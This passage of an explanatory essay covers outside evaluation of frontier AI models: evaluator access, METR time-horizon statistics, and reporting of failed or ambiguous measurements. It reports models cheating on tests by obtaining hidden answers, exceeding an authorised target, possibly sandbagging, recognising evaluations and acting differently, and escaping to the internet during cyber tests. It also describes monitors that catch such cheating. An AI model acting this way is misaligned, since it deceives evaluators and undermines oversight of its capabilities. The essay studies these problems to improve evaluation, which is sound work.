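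Since then, evaluators' access seems to have improved more than their testing time. METR and Apollo have been able to read models' reasoning in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5, and OpenAI now answers METR's written questions. But in 2026 SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and METR had half the Code's 20 days with Opus 5.5.

The 11 weeks at Anthropic are the exception. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented. But that work was not a test of one model before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

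### A hundred transcripts

An evaluation with five tasks and 20 runs of each produces 100 transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. If each takes 30 minutes to read, one person needs 50 hours to read them all. If the evaluation lasts ten business days, that is more than six of them.

The computers are much faster than the reader. If each run takes four hours and 20 can go at once, all 100 finish in 20 hours, provided they continue overnight. In this example, a second reader would help much more than a larger computing budget.

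Suppose the developer replaces the checkpoint at the end of the seventh day. The computers can repeat everything by the end of the next day, but the reader has 24 working hours left and another 50 hours of transcripts to read. The evaluator must find more readers, read only a sample or ask for an extension.

Software can do some of the transcript reading. METR used an AI monitor to check its 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff judged that 14 of them involved real cheating. At 30 minutes each, reading all 385 would have taken over 190 hours, while reading the 27 would take less than 14. But people never examine what the monitor misses. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, while a similar monitor for sandbagging caught only 79% of artificial examples. A report should therefore say how many transcripts people read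 and how many were checked only by software.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' first concern is security. A helpful-only model could help someone plan an attack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Tests can also go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its test, but the commercial evaluator Irregular had meant its test to be isolated.

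Companies also limit access to protect trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and aspects of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Outside testing also takes staff time, and a longer test may delay a release.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concludes that evaluators should receive only the minimum information they need and should first show that they can protect it. Similarly, OpenAI by default offers evaluators models intended for the public, and offers deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

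Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened what. An API can provide some deeper access while the model stays on the developer's computers. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce staff workload. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the more ambitious privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

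These measures protect against theft better than against accidents. A confidentiality agreement won't keep an AI agent off the internet, so an evaluator who wants a model with its safeguards removed should have to show that the test environment is secure.

The objection about release dates is harder to dismiss, because a longer test also gives the developer more time to change the model. Starting on an early checkpoint helps, and so does testing safeguards between launches, as the UK institute did. But the developer still has to include time in the release schedule from the start to repeat the important tests on the final version.

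The Forum's minimum is reasonable if the evaluator has a say in what it needs. If the developer alone decides what the evaluator gets, it also controls which claims outsiders can check. An evaluator that doesn't get something it asked for should say so in the report and narrow its claim accordingly.

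## Choosing, running and describing the capability tasks

Once the evaluator has a claim to examine and knows what access it will get, it needs tasks relevant to the claim. Before running a task, it helps to write down what a pass or a failure would show. A task that would lead to the same conclusion either way wastes testing time.

### From a task to a claim about risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common ways to draw conclusions about risk from test results. The easiest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous in biology. This usually works for models behind the frontier, but a model that beats all its predecessors needs a different argument. A weaker model may also need one if it has a new kind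 of ability, such as operating a computer.

A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help novices with a step that experts think stops most attackers, which for biological weapons might be practical laboratory work. If it can't, that is reassuring, provided the experts are right about the bottleneck. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluator compares how often each group succeeds. This method doesn't rely on that assumption, but it takes many people and a lot of time.

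METR's tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were ordinary software jobs, so METR needed an argument to connect them to its threat models. METR reasoned that making AI researchers ten times as fast would require almost fully automated engineering, because checking and correcting a model's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time researchers would need to write it themselves. A model that often fails at day-long programming tasks is not reliable enough for that. Success on the tasks would have been weaker evidence that a model was reliable enough, because, as METR noted, earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

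### The human baseline

A 60% score means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. METR measures difficulty by how long people take. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product. If they take one hour and four hours, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

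The people METR times know as little about the project as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone doing familiar work. Ignoring failed attempts makes the times too short. If five people try a task and only one finishes, in two hours, the recorded time is two hours, even though the other four would have needed longer or never finished.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raised models' estimated time horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the baseline therefore matter more for the claim that a model can do four-hour tasks than for the claim that its horizon is twice its predecessor's. However, if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, that could distort the trend as well. ErnestScribbler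 did not have the data to check this.

### Running and grading

METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix problems that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It runs the larger test set only after this. Keeping the two sets separate stops the evaluator from tuning the harness to the test tasks.

METR runs each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but it usually takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to check the results. That could easily use up the ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5.

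Repeated runs show how consistent a model is. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs of the same tasks can't replace more tasks, because a seventh failure on a task the model always fails adds almost no information.

Reading transcripts exposes cheating and faulty tasks. When METR reviewed failures by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some tasks had ambiguous instructions or required tools the model didn't have. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR acknowledged that its check was biased, because METR had reviewed only failures and would have missed faults that made a task too easy. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between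 the two models hardly changed.

Software can grade most of METR's tasks, but the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included some that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review article. When people grade the answers, a report should state who the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from an AI and how often they agreed.

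### Calculating a 50% time horizon

METR's original tasks ranged from ones that take a person a second to ones that take 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight. The curve can take this form:

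p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls with task length.

Suppose an invented model attempts 50 tasks six times each, with ten tasks at each of five lengths:

| Human time | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
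|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 60 | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 60 | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

These results fit the curve exactly when h is two hours and k is 1, though real results would scatter around it. Each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. The model's 50% time horizon is two hours, where the curve crosses 50%. Those two hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the model may have needed only a few minutes.

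A different set of 50 tasks would have given a somewhat different answer. To estimate how different, the evaluator resamples the results thousands of times. Each time, a computer draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws the attempts at each task, fits a new curve and records the new horizon. The range containing the middle 95% of these horizons is the 95% confidence interval.

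If all 300 attempts were independent, the interval in this example would run from roughly an hour and a half to two and a half hours. But if the model almost always got the same result whenever it repeated a task, the 300 attempts would contain little more information than 50, and the interval would run from about one hour to 3 hours 40 minutes. An evaluator that resampled the attempts but not the tasks would make its result look much more precise than it was.

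Even with 170 tasks, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The total number of tasks can also be misleading, because tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon add little to the estimate. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* complains that just 14 tasks dominated the discussion of AI in 2025.

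METR's method also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans need increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

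Horizon estimates can also change when the task suite changes. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but evaluators should still report which version they used.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. In the invented example, the odds are even for a two-hour task and double each time the task's length is halved, so they reach four to one at 30 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the task would have to take a person just over a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

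The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 2, the invented model's 80% horizon would be one hour. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

The success rate that matters depends on the threat model. Even 80% may be too low for a company deciding whether to leave an AI agent unsupervised. An attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a success needs a much lower rate. With a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success.

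### How hard the evaluator tried

Poor elicitation can halve a model's measured time horizon. If a bad harness crashed at random in a quarter of the invented model's attempts, the model's successes on one-hour tasks would fall from 40 to 30 out of 60, and its 50% horizon would fall from two hours to about one. Its 80% horizon would fall even further, because the model could no longer pass even the easiest tasks more than 75% of the time.

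A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, where a model may run out of tokens before it finishes. METR checked for this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by plotting the model's time horizon against the number of tokens used. The horizon rose only modestly beyond five million tokens per attempt, well below the limit of 32 million. If it had still been rising steeply at the limit, METR's result would have been only a lower bound on the model's horizon. A flat line shows only that more tokens wouldn't help much with that harness.

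Cost limits may matter less for the trend in time horizons. Redwood Research reports that horizons still doubled about every three months when it capped AI spending at 1/32 of what a person would cost on the same task. But a cap can lower a particular model's score, and an evaluator trying to rule out a danger needs to know by how much.

Evaluators should therefore report who did the elicitation, how long they spent on it, which harnesses and prompts they tried, and whether scores were still improving when they stopped. They should give the same information for any comparison model. If an evaluator spent a month on elicitation for last year's model and two days on the new one, a small difference between the models' scores is weak evidence of how much the new model has improved.

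### Test tasks and real work

METR mostly uses self-contained software tasks with clear instructions. It has found that time horizons have grown similarly in other fields, but their lengths vary widely between fields, and models do worse on messier work.

Developers now publish some evidence of how well models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

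Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that 80% horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough, because he extrapolated the benchmark figures from a different capability index. METR's times also come from people new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times longer. A customer should not assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of an employee's work.

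### Measuring by money instead of time

Time horizons usually depend on pass-or-fail results, so a model that narrowly misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing. They also don't fully specify how much a model or a person may spend on experiments. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that addresses both problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

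This assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If an agent stayed ahead of people however much it spent, it would have no expenditure horizon. By many definitions, a developer that had such agents in every area of its research would have automated AI R&D.

METR tried the method on the public NanoGPT Speedrun, the competition behind one of its tasks for Opus 5.5. To estimate the cost of human work, it asked two leading competitors about six of their improvements. The six took about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours of work per 1% reduction. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind the other improvements, and raised those estimates because the model's figures for the six were too low. Its final estimate was about 16 hours per 1% reduction, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

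Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on 32 GPUs, the chips used for training. Agents often declared themselves finished after little effort, so the harness prompted them to continue. METR reran the solutions that agents reported as improvements, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will seem to improve even when it hasn't.

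After this check, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. The competition's maintainer would have accepted around 70% of these two models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". For comparison, METR put the total value of the human work at about $250,000.

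The dollar figures depend heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest human cost, even the ranking of the two models changes. The $14,400 figure is also more than any agent could spend, so it presumably assumes that Opus 4.8 would have made no more progress after $10,000. The finding that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the cost of human labor.

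Choosing a starting point is also difficult. Other agents may already have found the easy improvements if it is recent. With an older starting point, the model may have seen later solutions in training, a problem METR found when it started from an earlier record. METR also did not measure people and AI working together, which is how most researchers use these models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

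### What to report about each task

Readers need the same basic facts whether the result is a time, a sum of money or a percentage. The right-hand column shows how an evaluator could fill in these fields for METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The ability tested and the claim it supports | Autonomous software work, as evidence about AI R&D automation and rogue replication |
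| Items and runs | Number of tasks, their range of difficulty and attempts at each | 170 tasks, with 385 runs from the two main sets checked for cheating |
| Model settings | Checkpoint, harness, tools, budget and elicitation effort | METR's own harness, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt |
| Grading | Who or what graded the work, and the pass mark | Success or failure, with clear cases of cheating counted as failures |
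| Baseline | Who set the human baseline, and under what conditions | Completion times, mostly from paid professionals |
| Known faults | Broken tasks, possible training on the tasks, and the effect on the score | 3 hours 28 minutes without seven problematic tasks, against 2 hours 42 minutes with them |
| Score that would have changed the conclusion | A figure or range, ideally fixed before testing | Roughly four hours, as calculated below |

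The last figure has to be calculated. METR projected that OpenAI's models could reach a 50% horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and argued that even 20 hours would be too short for either threat model. If the projection rises in proportion to the measured horizon, a measurement above about four hours would have pushed the projection past 20 hours, and METR would have needed a new argument for low risk. Excluding the seven problematic tasks raises the projection to only about 17 hours, so those faults don't threaten the conclusion. An evaluator can do this calculation before the first run, when it doesn't yet know the result.

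## Reporting a measurement that failed

An evaluator can run every task it planned and still not get an answer. The model may have broken the rules, solved so many tasks that nobody can tell where its limit is, or behaved well because it recognised a test. The scores can look normal in each case, and the evaluator has to decide what to publish.

### When the model breaks the rules

In June 2026, METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its usual suite of software tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness, so it calculated the horizon in three ways:

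| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, and 11,400 hours is roughly five and a half years of full-time work. METR wrote that it considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. By contrast, counting cheating as success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by less than 40%.

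Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed, though it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as success assumes that the model would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out makes the model look better if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, because most of the excluded attempts would have been failures.

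Suppose a model attempts eight-hour tasks 60 times, succeeding without cheating in 12 attempts, failing without cheating in 24 and cheating in 24. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% (12 out of 36) if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If these are the longest tasks in the suite, counting cheating as success puts the model's 50% horizon beyond anything the evaluator tested. Sol's case was worse because dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

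Even 11.3 hours is not a safe lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed still counted as success. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI's own tests of Sol show how much a misbehaviour rate can vary with the setting. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a later test with difficult or impossible tasks, in which Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. The tests counted different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but readers need to know the test conditions to interpret either one.

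An evaluator with enough time could repair the faults, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. Either way, it should publish the number of cheating attempts and the lengths of the tasks they affected. METR's post gives neither, so readers can't tell whether the large gap between its figures came from many attempts or from a few on very long tasks.

### The conclusion METR still drew

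METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

The time-horizon test alone could not have supported this conclusion. METR's earlier argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered horizons only up to 20 hours. Sol's horizon is below 20 hours under METR's standard rule, but the confidence interval for that estimate extends to 40 hours. Under the other two rules, the horizon is far above 20 hours.

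OpenAI's benchmark scores are useful evidence here. Cheating usually raises a score, so it wouldn't explain why a model looks unremarkable, although sandbagging could. But OpenAI supplied the scores, and METR did not publish them. The trend is weaker evidence because it predicts how a typical new model will perform, and one reason to test a model is to find out whether it is typical.

Later evidence suggests that METR was right. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Sol scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, scored 166. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Sol was less than one doubling behind GPT-6 Astra, which would be surprising if Sol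 had been far ahead of its time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, the level below Critical.

Readers in June had METR's judgement but none of this. That judgement rested largely on what OpenAI had told METR, and METR was right to say so and to avoid implying that the failed measurement supported its conclusion.

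### When the tasks are too easy

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used for Sol. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and to estimate it, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR reports that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that it has measured human times for just five of those. Researchers call a suite saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which model is better.

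If two hypothetical models had horizons of 32 and 64 hours, the curve from the previous section, with k equal to 1, would put their success rates on 16-hour tasks at 67% and 80%. With five such tasks in the suite and one attempt at each, the evaluator would expect 3.3 successes from the first model and 4 from the second, so one lucky result could hide the twofold difference in their horizons.

In May 2026, METR therefore gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". This is a lower bound, so the true horizon could be 17 hours or 100. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* said the model had completed some tasks that take skilled people "roughly 16 hours". The newsletter included METR's warning about noise, but "roughly" does not convey that METR could not find the upper end.

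Others concluded that Mythos had broken METR's graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at an 80% success rate. His point about reliability is fair, and Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the suite's range. But the 80% threshold is less relevant to attackers who can keep trying until they succeed.

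METR had anticipated the problem in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), noting that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed to build more tasks as capabilities advanced. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested newer models on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

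Longer tasks let evaluators measure somewhat more capable models, but they take a lot of work to calibrate. Timing five people on a 160-hour task takes 20 weeks of full-time work, so evaluators will often have to estimate the human time instead. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Very hard tasks can also fail to distinguish between models. Every AI-designed evaluation in METR's update failed, which shows that the models have a long way to go, but not which of them is closest.

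Developers can run out of hard tests too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI R&D ability, so the tests no longer helped to rule out the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

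Five of the 16 had at first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. If Anthropic questioned only those five, answers could change in only one direction. Mowshowitz also objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. Someone who saw a 10% chance would have answered no, so even 16 such answers would not rule out that the threshold had been reached.

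### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a result without making it look noisy. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 for Anthropic before release. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in the model's outputs that it did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment. He adds that the card doesn't specify how long Apollo had. Apollo could report that the outputs often referred to being tested, but it could not vouch for the model's alignment and had not found it misaligned. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said it was becoming harder to tell a "genuinely aligned" model from one "merely responding to the test".

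A test can provide much less evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and realistic, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If the model said in 80 of the runs that it suspected a test, the evaluator may trust only the other 20, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14%. If the model also suspected a test in those 20 but didn't say so, the results may provide almost no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

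A model may recognise a test without saying so. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, which had an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days, also found that the model mentioned being evaluated less often than its predecessor but was better at recognising an evaluation when asked.

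The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are ambiguous in the same way. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol voiced awareness of being evaluated far less than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI cautioned that Sol might be aware without saying so. METR, which could read Sol's raw chain of thought, saw it reason about the evaluation environment.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test awareness by suppressing the activity inside Opus 4.6 that is associated with recognising a test, then repeating its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, with little change on other tests. The ordinary results may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. But checking whether it is being tested may also help the model spot malicious requests in real use, in which case the ordinary results would be more accurate. Mowshowitz points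 out that the suppression reduced voiced awareness much more than silent awareness, so the true effect could be larger. Most outside evaluators couldn't run this experiment because it requires white-box access.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argues that models recognise tests because the tests share tell-tale language and components. If he is right, evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building more realistic ones, but they can't do this in three days.

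Evaluation awareness also makes a large improvement in behaviour hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases in the test where Sol did so in 48%. That may well be real progress, but METR had written in June that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6 Astra highly aware of evaluations, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness. Anyone who publishes a 0% result should also publish how often the model appeared to recognise that test.

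### One number, a range, a lower bound or no conclusion

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One number | The result under one scoring rule, in a form that is easy to compare | It hides how different the result would be under another rule |
| A range by scoring rule | How much the evaluator's own choices affect the result | Readers may quote whichever end suits them, or mistake it for a confidence interval |
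| A lower bound | What the model can do at a minimum | Readers may treat it as an estimate, or fill the gap with guesses |
| No conclusion | The evidence doesn't settle the question | Readers may assume that the evaluator found nothing wrong |

A single number is fine if every reasonable scoring rule leads to the same conclusion. Whether cheating counted as failure or success, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was below the roughly four hours that would have changed METR's argument, so METR could have published one figure and mentioned the other in a sentence. For Sol, one figure would have been seriously misleading. Transformer reported the other results and METR's warning, but still used the 11.3-hour figure to rank Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

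A range is more useful if the evaluator also says which part of it is most plausible. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for tasks the model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Because the suite was close to saturation, it puts the 50% time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. METR gave no such guidance for Sol's three figures, presumably because it had little basis for any.

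A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it is below one. This matters before release, when the usual question is whether the evaluator can rule a danger out. If the evaluator doesn't offer an upper limit, others will supply their own estimates. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate time horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Such an estimate assumes that the old relationship between the index and time horizons still holds in a range METR's suite can't measure.

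Declining to conclude is often the most honest choice, but the evaluator has to give its reason. METR sometimes leaves a model off its time-horizon page because it lacks the capacity to test it, so a missing figure doesn't show that a measurement failed. An evaluator in Apollo's position could state how many days it had, how many runs it completed, and in how many of them the model voiced awareness of being tested. It could then write that it reached no conclusion about alignment and estimate how much more time it would need. The developer should print that statement wherever it lists the evaluator as having tested the model.

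## Deciding whether a capability gain is incremental or sudden

An evaluator that gets a usable score still has to say how the new model compares with earlier ones. A gain is incremental if the model scores close to the trend of earlier models, and sudden if it scores well above that trend. The trend itself can also become steeper, with each new model improving on the last by more than earlier models did.

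If a developer's models gain 15 points a year on some index, a model released six months after its predecessor should score 7 or 8 points higher. A gain of 8 points would be incremental, and a gain of 25 would be sudden. A gain of 15 is harder to classify, because nobody can tell from that model alone whether the developer is now improving at 30 points a year or made a one-off jump and will return to 15 points a year.

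An incremental gain lets an evaluator rely on its earlier safety findings. If last year's model was far too weak to be dangerous and the new one is slightly better, most of the earlier safety argument still applies. A sudden gain can eliminate the whole safety margin in one release. If capabilities start improving faster, today's model may still be safe, but the evaluator will need a new safety argument sooner.

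### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's models in 2025. In August, it estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through AI R&D automation or rogue replication. METR considered it a big step forward that the evaluation covered near-future models as well as GPT-5. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived in November, METR therefore asked whether it was the kind of incremental development that the August conclusion already covered.

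METR called the new model's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 to 350 minutes) an on-trend improvement. The 80% horizon rose from 26 minutes to about 30. The tasks that METR scored by hand and the benchmark results that OpenAI shared also pointed to a mild improvement.

An on-trend score alone would not have been enough to call the gain incremental. METR also had to consider whether anything else relevant to risk had changed, such as the model's design, the tools it could use or the behaviour its training rewarded. A model that scored on trend but had learned to hide its reasoning would have needed a fresh assessment. On these points METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances, so part of the case for "incremental" came from the developer. One assurance was that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with the growth in effective training compute, which is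 roughly the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it.

### Checking the trend

Readers can check the "on-trend" verdict. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 104 days later. If horizons double every d days, the predicted horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 137 × 2^(104/d) minutes.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
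| 207 days, or just under seven months | 194 minutes |
| 122 days, or about four months | 247 minutes |
| 89 days, or about three months | 308 minutes |
| *Measured result* | *162 minutes (75 to 350)* |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a long-run doubling time of seven months, and in 2025 METR also used a faster recent trend of four months. The 89-day figure is METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2024. It comes from a later task suite, so METR could not have used it in November, and applying it to GPT-5's older score is only a rough check. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR had added tasks that take people longer and removed flawed ones. It also puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, so the update doesn't give a single agreed rate either.

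All three predictions lie inside the measured interval, so the result can't show which trend OpenAI was on. METR acknowledged that the result was within the 95% confidence intervals of both the seven-month and the four-month trends.

The measured 162 minutes is also lower than every prediction in the table, though METR placed it between its two trends. The comparisons differ because METR's trend lines run through many models, while the table starts from GPT-5's own score. For 162 minutes to be above the seven-month line in November, that line must have been below about 115 minutes in August, so GPT-5 was already above it. Someone who compared only the two models would calculate a doubling time of about 430 days and might think that progress had slowed sharply.

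This test could have clearly detected only a large jump. The interval extends from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction, so the model would have needed a horizon of about 11 hours, nearly five times GPT-5's, for the whole interval to lie above the 89-day prediction. METR estimated that its suite could measure horizons of at least about ten hours, based on a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. A jump might therefore have reached the limits of the suite before it became statistically clear.

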